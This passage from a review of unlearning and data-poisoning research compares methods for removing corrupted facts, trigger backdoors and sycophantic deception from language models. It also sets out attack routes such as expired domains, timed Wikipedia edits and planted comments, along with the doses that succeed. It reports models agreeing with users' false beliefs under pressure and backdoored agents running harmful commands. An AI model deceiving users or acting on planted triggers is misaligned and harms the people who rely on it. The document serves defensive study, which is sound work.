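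Rezaei and colleagues' conclusion that gradient ascent and KL fail to restore knowledge holds for their main passages, but both methods restored much of it with passages from the different prompts. Gradient ascent regained about half of the lost accuracy and KL about two thirds, compared with 85% for NPO. The three methods ranked in the same order with both sets of passages.

All three failed in the last row, where Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names such as "John" in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the people, placing each person in a mix of false contexts. They say the reason for the failure is unclear. One possibility is that these passages seldom contain the particular wrong answers the model later gives, so making the passages less likely doesn't make those answers less likely.

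NPO also restored little where the clean model had been unsure. It mostly recovered citizenship and languages, which Llama-3 knew well, but usually not causes of death or awards. The settings for all three methods came from tests on 100 of the facts with their correct answers. A developer with only the corrupted passages would have to look up some of the correct answers before tuning a method this way.

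### A backdoor with one poisoned example in twenty identified

Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, studied a problem closer to Goel and colleagues'. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a poisoned version of Dolly-15k, a collection of instructions and answers. The training data held 7,192 clean examples and 799 poisoned ones, about 10%. Each poisoned example had a trigger in the instruction and a fluent piece of science fiction as the answer. The unlearning methods received about 40 of the poisoned examples (an identified fraction of 0.05) and three times as many clean ones.

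The triggers fall into three families: changes to characters, to formatting or symbols, and to wording or context. In each family, the researchers trained the model on some variants and held back others for testing. Examples of triggers include "aloha" at the end of a question and ">>>" at the start.

RapidUn trains the model away from the poisoned answers and towards the clean ones, weighting each example separately. It sets the weights by estimating how strongly each of the roughly 160 examples influences the others. Broadly, an identified poisoned example gets more weight if it affects the other poisoned examples and less if it affects the clean ones. In the trigger tests, the method also subtracts influence estimates based only on the poisoned answers' words, which makes the final weights harder to interpret. The weights average 1 and stay fixed during training.

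| Model | Attack success, seen triggers | Attack success, unseen triggers | Perplexity on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Training on the clean examples only | 86.0% | 47.2% | 54.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| LoReUn (weights examples by their loss) | 21.4% | 12.5% | 44.9 |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retraining without any of the poison | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

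The unseen triggers test whether a repair reaches variants that were never in the training data. The backdoor was weaker on them from the start, which may explain why RapidUn's rate is also lower on them. If retraining counts as a complete repair, RapidUn achieved about 87% of that repair on the seen triggers and 88% on the unseen ones, so the removal generalised as far as the backdoor did. Since the variants belong to the same three families, this doesn't show that the repair would work on an unrelated trigger.

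Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of identified examples, a small language-model counterpart to the curves from image classifiers. After unlearning with RapidUn, the attack succeeded on seen triggers 24% of the time with 10 identified examples (about 1.3% of the poison), 19% with 20, 15% with 40 and 13% with 80. Plain gradient ascent did worse but improved faster, from 39% to 19%, so RapidUn's weighting matters most when the developer has found very few of the poisoned examples.

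These figures measure forgetting. Zhao and colleagues detect an attack by looking for words typical of the science-fiction answers, so a wrong answer about houseplants would pass if it didn't mention asteroids. A check with a language model as judge gave nearly the same rates and also caught off-topic answers, but it didn't grade correctness. In one published example, a user asks for five ways to look after houseplants and adds "ALOHA". The gradient-ascent model recommends asteroid water, while the RapidUn model gives sensible advice about light, watering and repotting. The RapidUn model's answer is restored, but one example is little evidence of how often that happens.

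Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts correct text, so lower is better. RapidUn closed only about 30% of the gap between the poisoned model and the retrained one. In a repeat with Mistral-7B, another open model, attack success on seen triggers fell from 62.5% to 22.4%, but perplexity rose from 43.5 to 46.9.

On the larger Alpaca-57k collection, RapidUn was 77 times faster than retraining, taking 0.13 hours instead of 10.01. But it lowered attack success on seen triggers by only 29.0 points, compared with 96.7 for retraining. A company worried about a deliberate attack would probably choose to retrain.

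The corruption here entered during instruction fine-tuning, after the model had learned to answer questions well. That may be why so few examples were enough, since the model could still answer normally once the trigger lost its effect.

### Removing a habit that nobody planted

Sometimes the developer knows the bad behaviour but not which data caused it. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1 below). Both answer many questions correctly when asked plainly, but agree with a user's false belief when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells them to please the user. The behaviour was already in the released models, so there is no known corrupted set and no identified fraction of it, and the results don't measure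 how well a method would trace or remove particular bad data.

Each identified example is a pair of the model's own answers. Tang and Khanna ask the same question with and without the pressure, and keep the question only if the model answers honestly without the pressure and deceptively with it. The honest answer then serves as the target for correction.

NPO removed most of QwQ's deception, from 66.6% of held-out questions to 2.5%, but it restored much less of the truth. The paper's forgetting score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the deception removed ($a$) and the lost accuracy regained ($b$):

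$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

NPO scored 0.45 on QwQ with $a$ at 0.96, so $b$ was about 0.29. Many of the answers that were still flagged no longer contained the false claim but still flattered the user by saying the guess was very close. On R1, NPO removed half of the deception and regained about a quarter of the accuracy. A different setting worked much better on QwQ but made R1 produce fluent, meaningless text.

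This looks very different from NPO's success on RESTOR. NPO lowers the probability of the bad answer without specifying a replacement, so the result depends on the model's next most likely answer. That is probably the fact it had learned before in the case of Mandela's birthplace, but it may be a vaguer compliment if the model is instructed to please.

Training the model to give its own honest answer under pressure avoids that uncertainty. It cut deception to 0.7% on QwQ and 2.5% on R1, and left scores on MMLU and school mathematics about the same. But the models also learned to ignore the system prompt more often. They each kept only 2 of the 30 secrets they were asked to keep, down from 27 and 28. R1 followed 54.8% of harmless system-prompt instructions, down from 82.4%.

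Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, makes two changes. The target answer first acknowledges the pressure and then sets it aside, and the retain set includes harmless uses of system prompts, such as formatting rules and secrets. With both changes, deception fell to 1.0% and 2.5%, and the models kept 28 and 25 secrets. QwQ's accuracy under pressure rose from 4.9% before the repair to 73.1%, about the same as without pressure.

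However, ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers to new questions undid the repair, raising PACT's deception rate on QwQ from 2.9% to 71.8%, as high as in the original model. These rates come from an automatic check and are slightly higher than the judged rates. A hundred steps on honest answers had little effect on a simpler version of the repair. A developer who has found only part of the bad data could undo the repair by training the model further on data that contains the rest.

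### Retain questions close to the removed material

Mathematics scores did not reveal the loss of system-prompt use because those tests have no system prompt. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, found a similar gap in WMDP. Only a few MMLU questions are about microbiology or computer security, so a method can destroy harmless knowledge in those fields and barely change the overall score. They used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe "boundary" questions in each field, on topics closely related to the hazardous ones.

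The table gives accuracies for Zephyr-7B, an open model, after removal of the hazardous biology.

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | MMLU | MMLU biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| RMU (scrambles the model's internal response to the topic) | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| ELM (trains the model to answer like a novice) | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
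| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |

RMU barely lowered the model's MMLU score, but accuracy on the boundary questions fell by 51 points. The original model's 98% is suspiciously high for questions meant to be at doctoral level, since it got only 72% on school and college biology. The wording may give the answers away. A human expert checked the security questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. Even so, the model lost some ability, because it can no longer answer many of the questions it could answer before.

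The model may have lost the ability to use the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. When Diamant and colleagues put a few other boundary questions and their answers before each question, ELM's score rose from 28% to 93%.

Supposedly removed knowledge can come back in the same way. On Llama-3-8B, NPO cut accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 69.1% to 29.5%, but prompts optimised to extract the knowledge brought it back to 54.2%. With RMU, accuracy stayed at 28.1%, though the model also scored close to chance on safe biology.

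WMDP covers accurate knowledge from original pretraining, so none of this measures correction directly, but both tests would also work for corrective unlearning. After correcting what a model learned about Mandela's birthplace, a developer should check other facts about him and the birthplaces of similar people. She should also try to extract the false answer, which RESTOR doesn't test because it uses a single standard form of question. The false answer, "United States", may still be in the model after NPO, just as "South Africa" was still there after the corruption.

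### Going back to an earlier state

RESTOR and RapidUn start with a sound model and add the bad data last. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues propose a method for cases where the bad data is followed by training worth keeping. Otherwise, the developer could simply return to a checkpoint, one of the copies of a model that developers usually save during training, from before the bad data arrived. Their method also uses such a checkpoint. As in CUTS, they fine-tune on bad examples and subtract the resulting change in the weights from the final model, but they fine-tune the checkpoint instead of the damaged model. They argue that a model already trained on the bad documents gives a poorer estimate of their effect. They report that a checkpoint can help even if hundreds of billions of training tokens separate it from the bad documents, although closer ones work better.

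The studies here tested unlearning on documents added in fine-tuning or continued pretraining. None of them planted corruption during pretraining from scratch, where a model may be trained on a false fact before the true one, or never learn the true one well. The closest case is RESTOR's weakly known facts, which NPO usually failed to restore.

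## Corrupted data in web-scale pretraining, and how far the benchmarks resemble it

Several groups have planted corrupted documents in pretraining data, the large body of mostly web-based text that a language model learns from before it is trained to follow instructions. They studied whether attacks work and didn't test unlearning methods, but their results give some idea of what the developer of a large model would have to find and repair.

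### How bad data can enter a corpus

Many image datasets are too large to distribute, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, somebody else can buy the name and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more vulnerable because more of their domains had expired. The buyer can replace a picture but not its caption, whereas a label error leaves the picture intact and gives it the wrong label.

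Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. After they reported the problem, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which use a digital fingerprint of each original picture to detect whether it has been replaced.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. It publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to appear in one even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. Using an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that this would be up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. The newer Dolma 3 corpus relies much less on Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at 0.067%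 of its documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%.

Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections instead. They posted nothing on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, replaced comments in saved copies with planted ones, and applied the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 had used. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters:

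$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

If an attacker posted on every page with a comment section, about 0.13% of all crawled pages would enter the corpus with a planted comment. Many sites have defences against automated posting, so the real figure would be lower. The poisoned share of words would be much smaller than the share of pages, because the average planted comment had 37.5 words.

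The filters rejected most of these pages for reasons that had little to do with the poison. Only 7.2% passed even when the pages kept their original comments.

### What small doses do

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data in their main tests. They then trained each model further in the two usual stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained larger models and measured the poison by number of documents instead of percentage of the data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models that operate a computer by typing commands, and planted a backdoor that makes them run a harmful command. Their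 later training also included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

| Study | Parameters | Dose | Planted behaviour | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of tokens | gibberish after a trigger; repeating a private prompt; biased or false comparisons; obeying unsafe requests | all survived except obeying unsafe requests |
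| Zhang and colleagues | the same | 0.001% | gibberish after a trigger | survived |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents (0.00016% of tokens in the largest model) | gibberish after a trigger | not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% | preferring one company to another | mostly faded |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% | running a harmful command | survived, more strongly in larger models |
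| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.0005% | running a harmful command | 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size they tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack never succeeded with 100 documents in their experiments.

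The two studies of gibberish roughly agree when doses are counted in tokens. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens and 100 contained about 168,000. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 100 billion tokens, a dose of 0.001%, or a million tokens, clearly worked, and a tenth of that did not clearly work. Both thresholds are somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens, although one group measured before the later training stages and the other after them.

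A more complicated behaviour seems to need many more poisoned documents. The lowest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, and it worked on 1.4% of prompts. Even that rate is generous, because a prompt counted as a success if the model produced at least one harmful command in 32 attempts. At a dose of 0.1%, the same kind of trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts. Another trigger, made of ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, worked on 92.7%. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple attack and may not hold for every backdoor.

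The effect of model size differs between studies. With the ordinary-text trigger, Hu and colleagues' attack worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the planted preference lasted less well in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters and a dose of 0.1%, it raised the rate at which the model favoured the chosen company by 19 points before SFT and by 2.6 points after it. The remaining effect may be mostly noise, since a dose a hundred times smaller left 2.3 points. One explanation for the difference between the studies is that clean fine-tuning data never contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to remove the backdoor, while a general preference doesn't depend on a trigger and is easier to remove. But Zhang and colleagues' biased comparisons had no trigger either, and they survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

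False statements in training data can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) planted medical misinformation in a widely used training corpus. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a poisoning rate of 0.001% increased harmful completions by 4.8% but did not change scores on standard language benchmarks.

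### What an audit would find

If the developer audits data at random and detects corruption perfectly, as Goel and colleagues assume, α on average equals the share of the corpus she inspects. To reach α = 0.1, the lowest value in their benchmark, she has to inspect a tenth of the corpus. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 26 billion tokens.

If the corpus contains 250 bad documents and she inspects a share $q$ of it, the chance of finding at least one is

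$$1-(1-q)^{250}.$$

The next table shows this calculation for the 260-billion-token corpus. The last column assumes three words for every four tokens and a person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Share inspected | Bad documents found, on average | Chance of finding any | Years of reading for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.025 | 2.5% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 22% | 6.5 |
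| 1% | 2.5 | 92% | 65 |
| 10% | 25 | almost 100% | 650 |

A team that reads 0.1% of the corpus will probably find no corrupted documents. If it finds any, it will most likely find only one, which gives α = 0.004. In the closest image test, Potion had a single poisoned image to work from.

A language model could read the documents instead, but its detection would be imperfect. Suppose the average document has 1,000 tokens, so the corpus has 260 million documents, and the language model wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. It would flag about 26,000 clean documents along with at most 250 bad ones. Someone would have to check all the flagged documents, or the unlearning method would have to work with an identified subset that is 99% clean.

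With a heavier dose, the developer finds more examples, but α stays just as low. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% dose is about 500,000 documents. Reading 0.1% of that corpus would turn up about 500 of them, ten times as many as the company has, but α would still be only 0.001. Goel and colleagues' benchmark has no case that combines this many examples with so low an α. That combination matters because SSD depends on the number of examples found, while retraining depends on how much poison is left.

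Souly and colleagues' results suggest roughly how many poisoned documents can be left in a corpus. Since 100 documents never planted their backdoor, a developer facing 250 would be safe after removing 150, or 60%. She would have to remove 80% if there were 500, and 99% if there were 10,000. To find that many by random audit, she would have to inspect the same shares of the corpus.

### Leads give more examples and a worse sample

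In practice, a developer would follow leads, such as the tip-offs that Goel and colleagues mention. Suppose someone has placed the 250 documents on five websites, 50 on each, and a user reports one of the documents. By checking everything else from that site, the developer finds all 50 documents there and reaches α = 0.2. A random audit would need to cover a fifth of the corpus to find as many.

The 50 documents may share a topic, layout and writing style that have nothing to do with the attack. A method that compares them with the rest of the corpus could damage what the model knows about that topic and miss the other four sites, where the attacker may have used different wording. The developer also can't estimate the total number of bad documents from a tip-off. If a random audit of 1% of the corpus finds three, there are probably a few hundred, but the 50 from a tip-off could be all of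 them or a small part.

How much of the poison can be found from one known example depends on how it got in. Someone who buys an expired domain controls all the images on it, so one poisoned image leads to the rest. Fingerprints work even better because they reveal every image that has changed since the maintainer listed it. They also flag harmless changes, such as a site resizing its images, so α is close to 1 but the identified subset contains many clean images. In the Δ-Influence tests, where the flagged data had the same mixture, leaving all of it out of training worked better than SSD or SCRUB.

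Planted comments are harder to trace because an attacker can scatter them across thousands of unrelated sites. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as suspect.

### How the test conditions compare

| Condition | Image benchmarks | Language-model unlearning tests | Pretraining on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted share | 0.2% to 10% in the first benchmark | about 10% in RapidUn | 0.00016% to 0.1% in most planted tests; unknown in real corpora |
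| Identified fraction | mostly 0.1 to 1.0 | about 0.01 to 0.1 in RapidUn; 1.0 in RESTOR | about the share inspected, unless there is a lead |
| Labels | one correct class per picture | known facts or clean answers | usually none |
| Affected domain | known to the researcher | known to the researcher | often unknown to the developer |
| Several corruptions at once | rarely | no | likely, but the planted tests mostly use one at a time |
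| Clean data flagged by mistake | only with Δ-Influence | true sentences inside RESTOR's false passages | likely |
| Duplicates | not varied | not varied | the same text can enter through several sources |
| Training after the corruption | usually none | usually none | SFT, preference training and often reinforcement learning |
| Cost of retraining | minutes to hours on one graphics card | hours | up to hundreds of millions of dollars |

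The cost in the last row comes from Diamant and colleagues, who give it for the largest models.

One difference, the lower poisoning rate, could make the real problem easier. In the idealised calculation for SSD, the backdoor's weight had an importance ratio of 100 when 1% of the data was poisoned. At 0.00016% the ratio would be more than 600,000, so the weight would stand out far more clearly. This would help only if a large language model keeps such a backdoor in a few weights and two or three documents are enough to locate them. The pretraining studies don't examine either condition.

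The form of the poison is probably a bigger obstacle. In the image benchmarks, a poisoned picture looks like the pictures the model later gets wrong. Many of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents are ordinary prose, while the harm is a command that the finished model generates. The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining and emerged only when SFT trained the model to act on requests. A method that makes the model less likely to generate the documents might therefore not stop it from generating the command. This may also be why the repairs failed on RESTOR's swapped names.

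The affected domain is also much harder to detect. Without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models almost never produced the harmful command, and they scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. A developer who has a few suspicious documents but doesn't recognise the trigger in them can't measure whether a repair has worked or use attack success to choose a method's settings.

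Zhang and colleagues point out that text from Wikipedia may also reach a corpus through Common Crawl. If the developer deletes only the identified copy, the other stays in the retain set, and the model can still learn the corrupted text from it during retraining or during any unlearning that trains on that set. Searching for exact copies takes little compute but misses paraphrases.

### Filtering before training

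A filter that catches the bad documents before training makes unlearning unnecessary, because the model never learns the behaviour and an attacker has nothing to recover. Unlearning does not guarantee this. Diamant and colleagues could often extract knowledge that a method had supposedly removed.

But a developer has to build the filter before knowing what the attack looks like. Standard quality filters are a poor substitute, since in Graf and colleagues' tests they let through planted comments almost as often as genuine ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and similar unnatural text but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

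Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need near-perfect recall, catching almost every poisoned document. Their own results suggest that lower recall could be enough for at least one attack. In single training runs with an unusual string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts at a dose of 0.1% and on 0.8% at 0.01%. A filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents would have produced roughly that reduction. The filter would need to catch a larger share if the attacker could plant ten times as much, and Hu and colleagues did not test lower doses with the more effective ordinary-text trigger.

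Filters can also remove good text. Dropping all user comments, one of the options that Graf and colleagues discuss, would discard the honest ones too. Preferring trusted sources removes less good text in some fields than in others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that most of the medical concepts in its training corpus, The Pile, come from PubMed's collections of research papers and abstracts. A developer could therefore filter medical claims from elsewhere on the web strictly and still keep much of the medical content, whereas advice on cars or cooking has no equally obvious source.

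### Tracing a bad answer to its documents

Filtering requires the developer to guess what future attacks will look like, while tracing starts from harm that has already appeared. If tracing works, it gives the developer a list of suspect documents, which an unlearning method needs anyway, so tracing complements unlearning more than it competes with it.

Δ-Influence traced errors in small image datasets, but its error rate would be a serious problem at this scale. In the CIFAR-10 patch test, it flagged nearly 5% of the clean images. At that rate, a corpus of 260 million documents with 250 bad ones would produce about 12 million false alarms. Removing 5% of a text corpus might not hurt a language model much, but nobody could check the flagged documents by hand.

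Influence functions also take a lot of computation, because they need a gradient for every document under suspicion. Computing gradients for the whole corpus takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. A pretraining run often makes only about one pass, so an exhaustive search could take as much computation as retraining. The developer would first have to narrow the search, for example to documents that share unusual words with the bad answer. This should work for a false claim about a particular drug, but it could easily miss a document that never mentions the subject of the answer.

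### Going back to a checkpoint, or training further

A developer who has saved checkpoints could return to one from before the poisoned data was used and rerun the rest of training without it. Unlike unlearning, this produces a model that was never trained on the bad data. It takes much less compute than full retraining if the poison was all in one late batch.

But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the run, the first appears on average after 0.4% of it, so starting from a completely clean checkpoint avoids almost no retraining. The developer might accept a checkpoint trained on some of them. Since 100 documents never planted Souly and colleagues' backdoor in a full run, she could perhaps resume about 40% of the way through, when the model has trained on about 100. That would still mean repeating 60% of the original training, and she would first have to remove the remaining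 poisoned documents, which requires having found most of them, as full retraining does.

Souly and colleagues also tested the effect of further training on clean data. They took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German, and then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. Those 1,700 steps are only a little over 1% of a full Pythia run, so longer training might have removed it. Clean training has a big advantage over unlearning because it needs no identified samples, but the developer can't tell when to stop unless she knows the trigger. The later stages of training don't reliably remove poisoning either, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests they removed one of four attacks.

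Someone who can't repair the model can still check what it produces. Alber and colleagues compared a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, and that 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful. For models that operate a computer, Hu and colleagues recommend screening commands before they run. Both approaches work without any knowledge of the bad documents, but they leave the corruption in the model and need a reliable way to recognise a bad answer or a dangerous command.

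### Poisoned models for a benchmark

A benchmark for this setting needs models whose developers planted known corruption during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues announced plans to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven kinds or doses of poison, five model sizes and three stages of training. They also designed their code so that anyone can regenerate the same poisoned documents. With the checkpoints and code, a researcher could choose what fraction of the poisoned documents to identify, using a random or biased sample, and test whether a method removes the backdoor before or after SFT and DPO. She would also need comparable models trained without the poison, to know what a complete repair looks like.

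The largest models that Zhang and colleagues trained have 7 billion parameters and used about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run, so they are still far from commercial scale. To help study attacks and detection, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately include harmless backdoors in their own large training runs. The resulting models would also let developers test unlearning at a scale where retraining is expensive.
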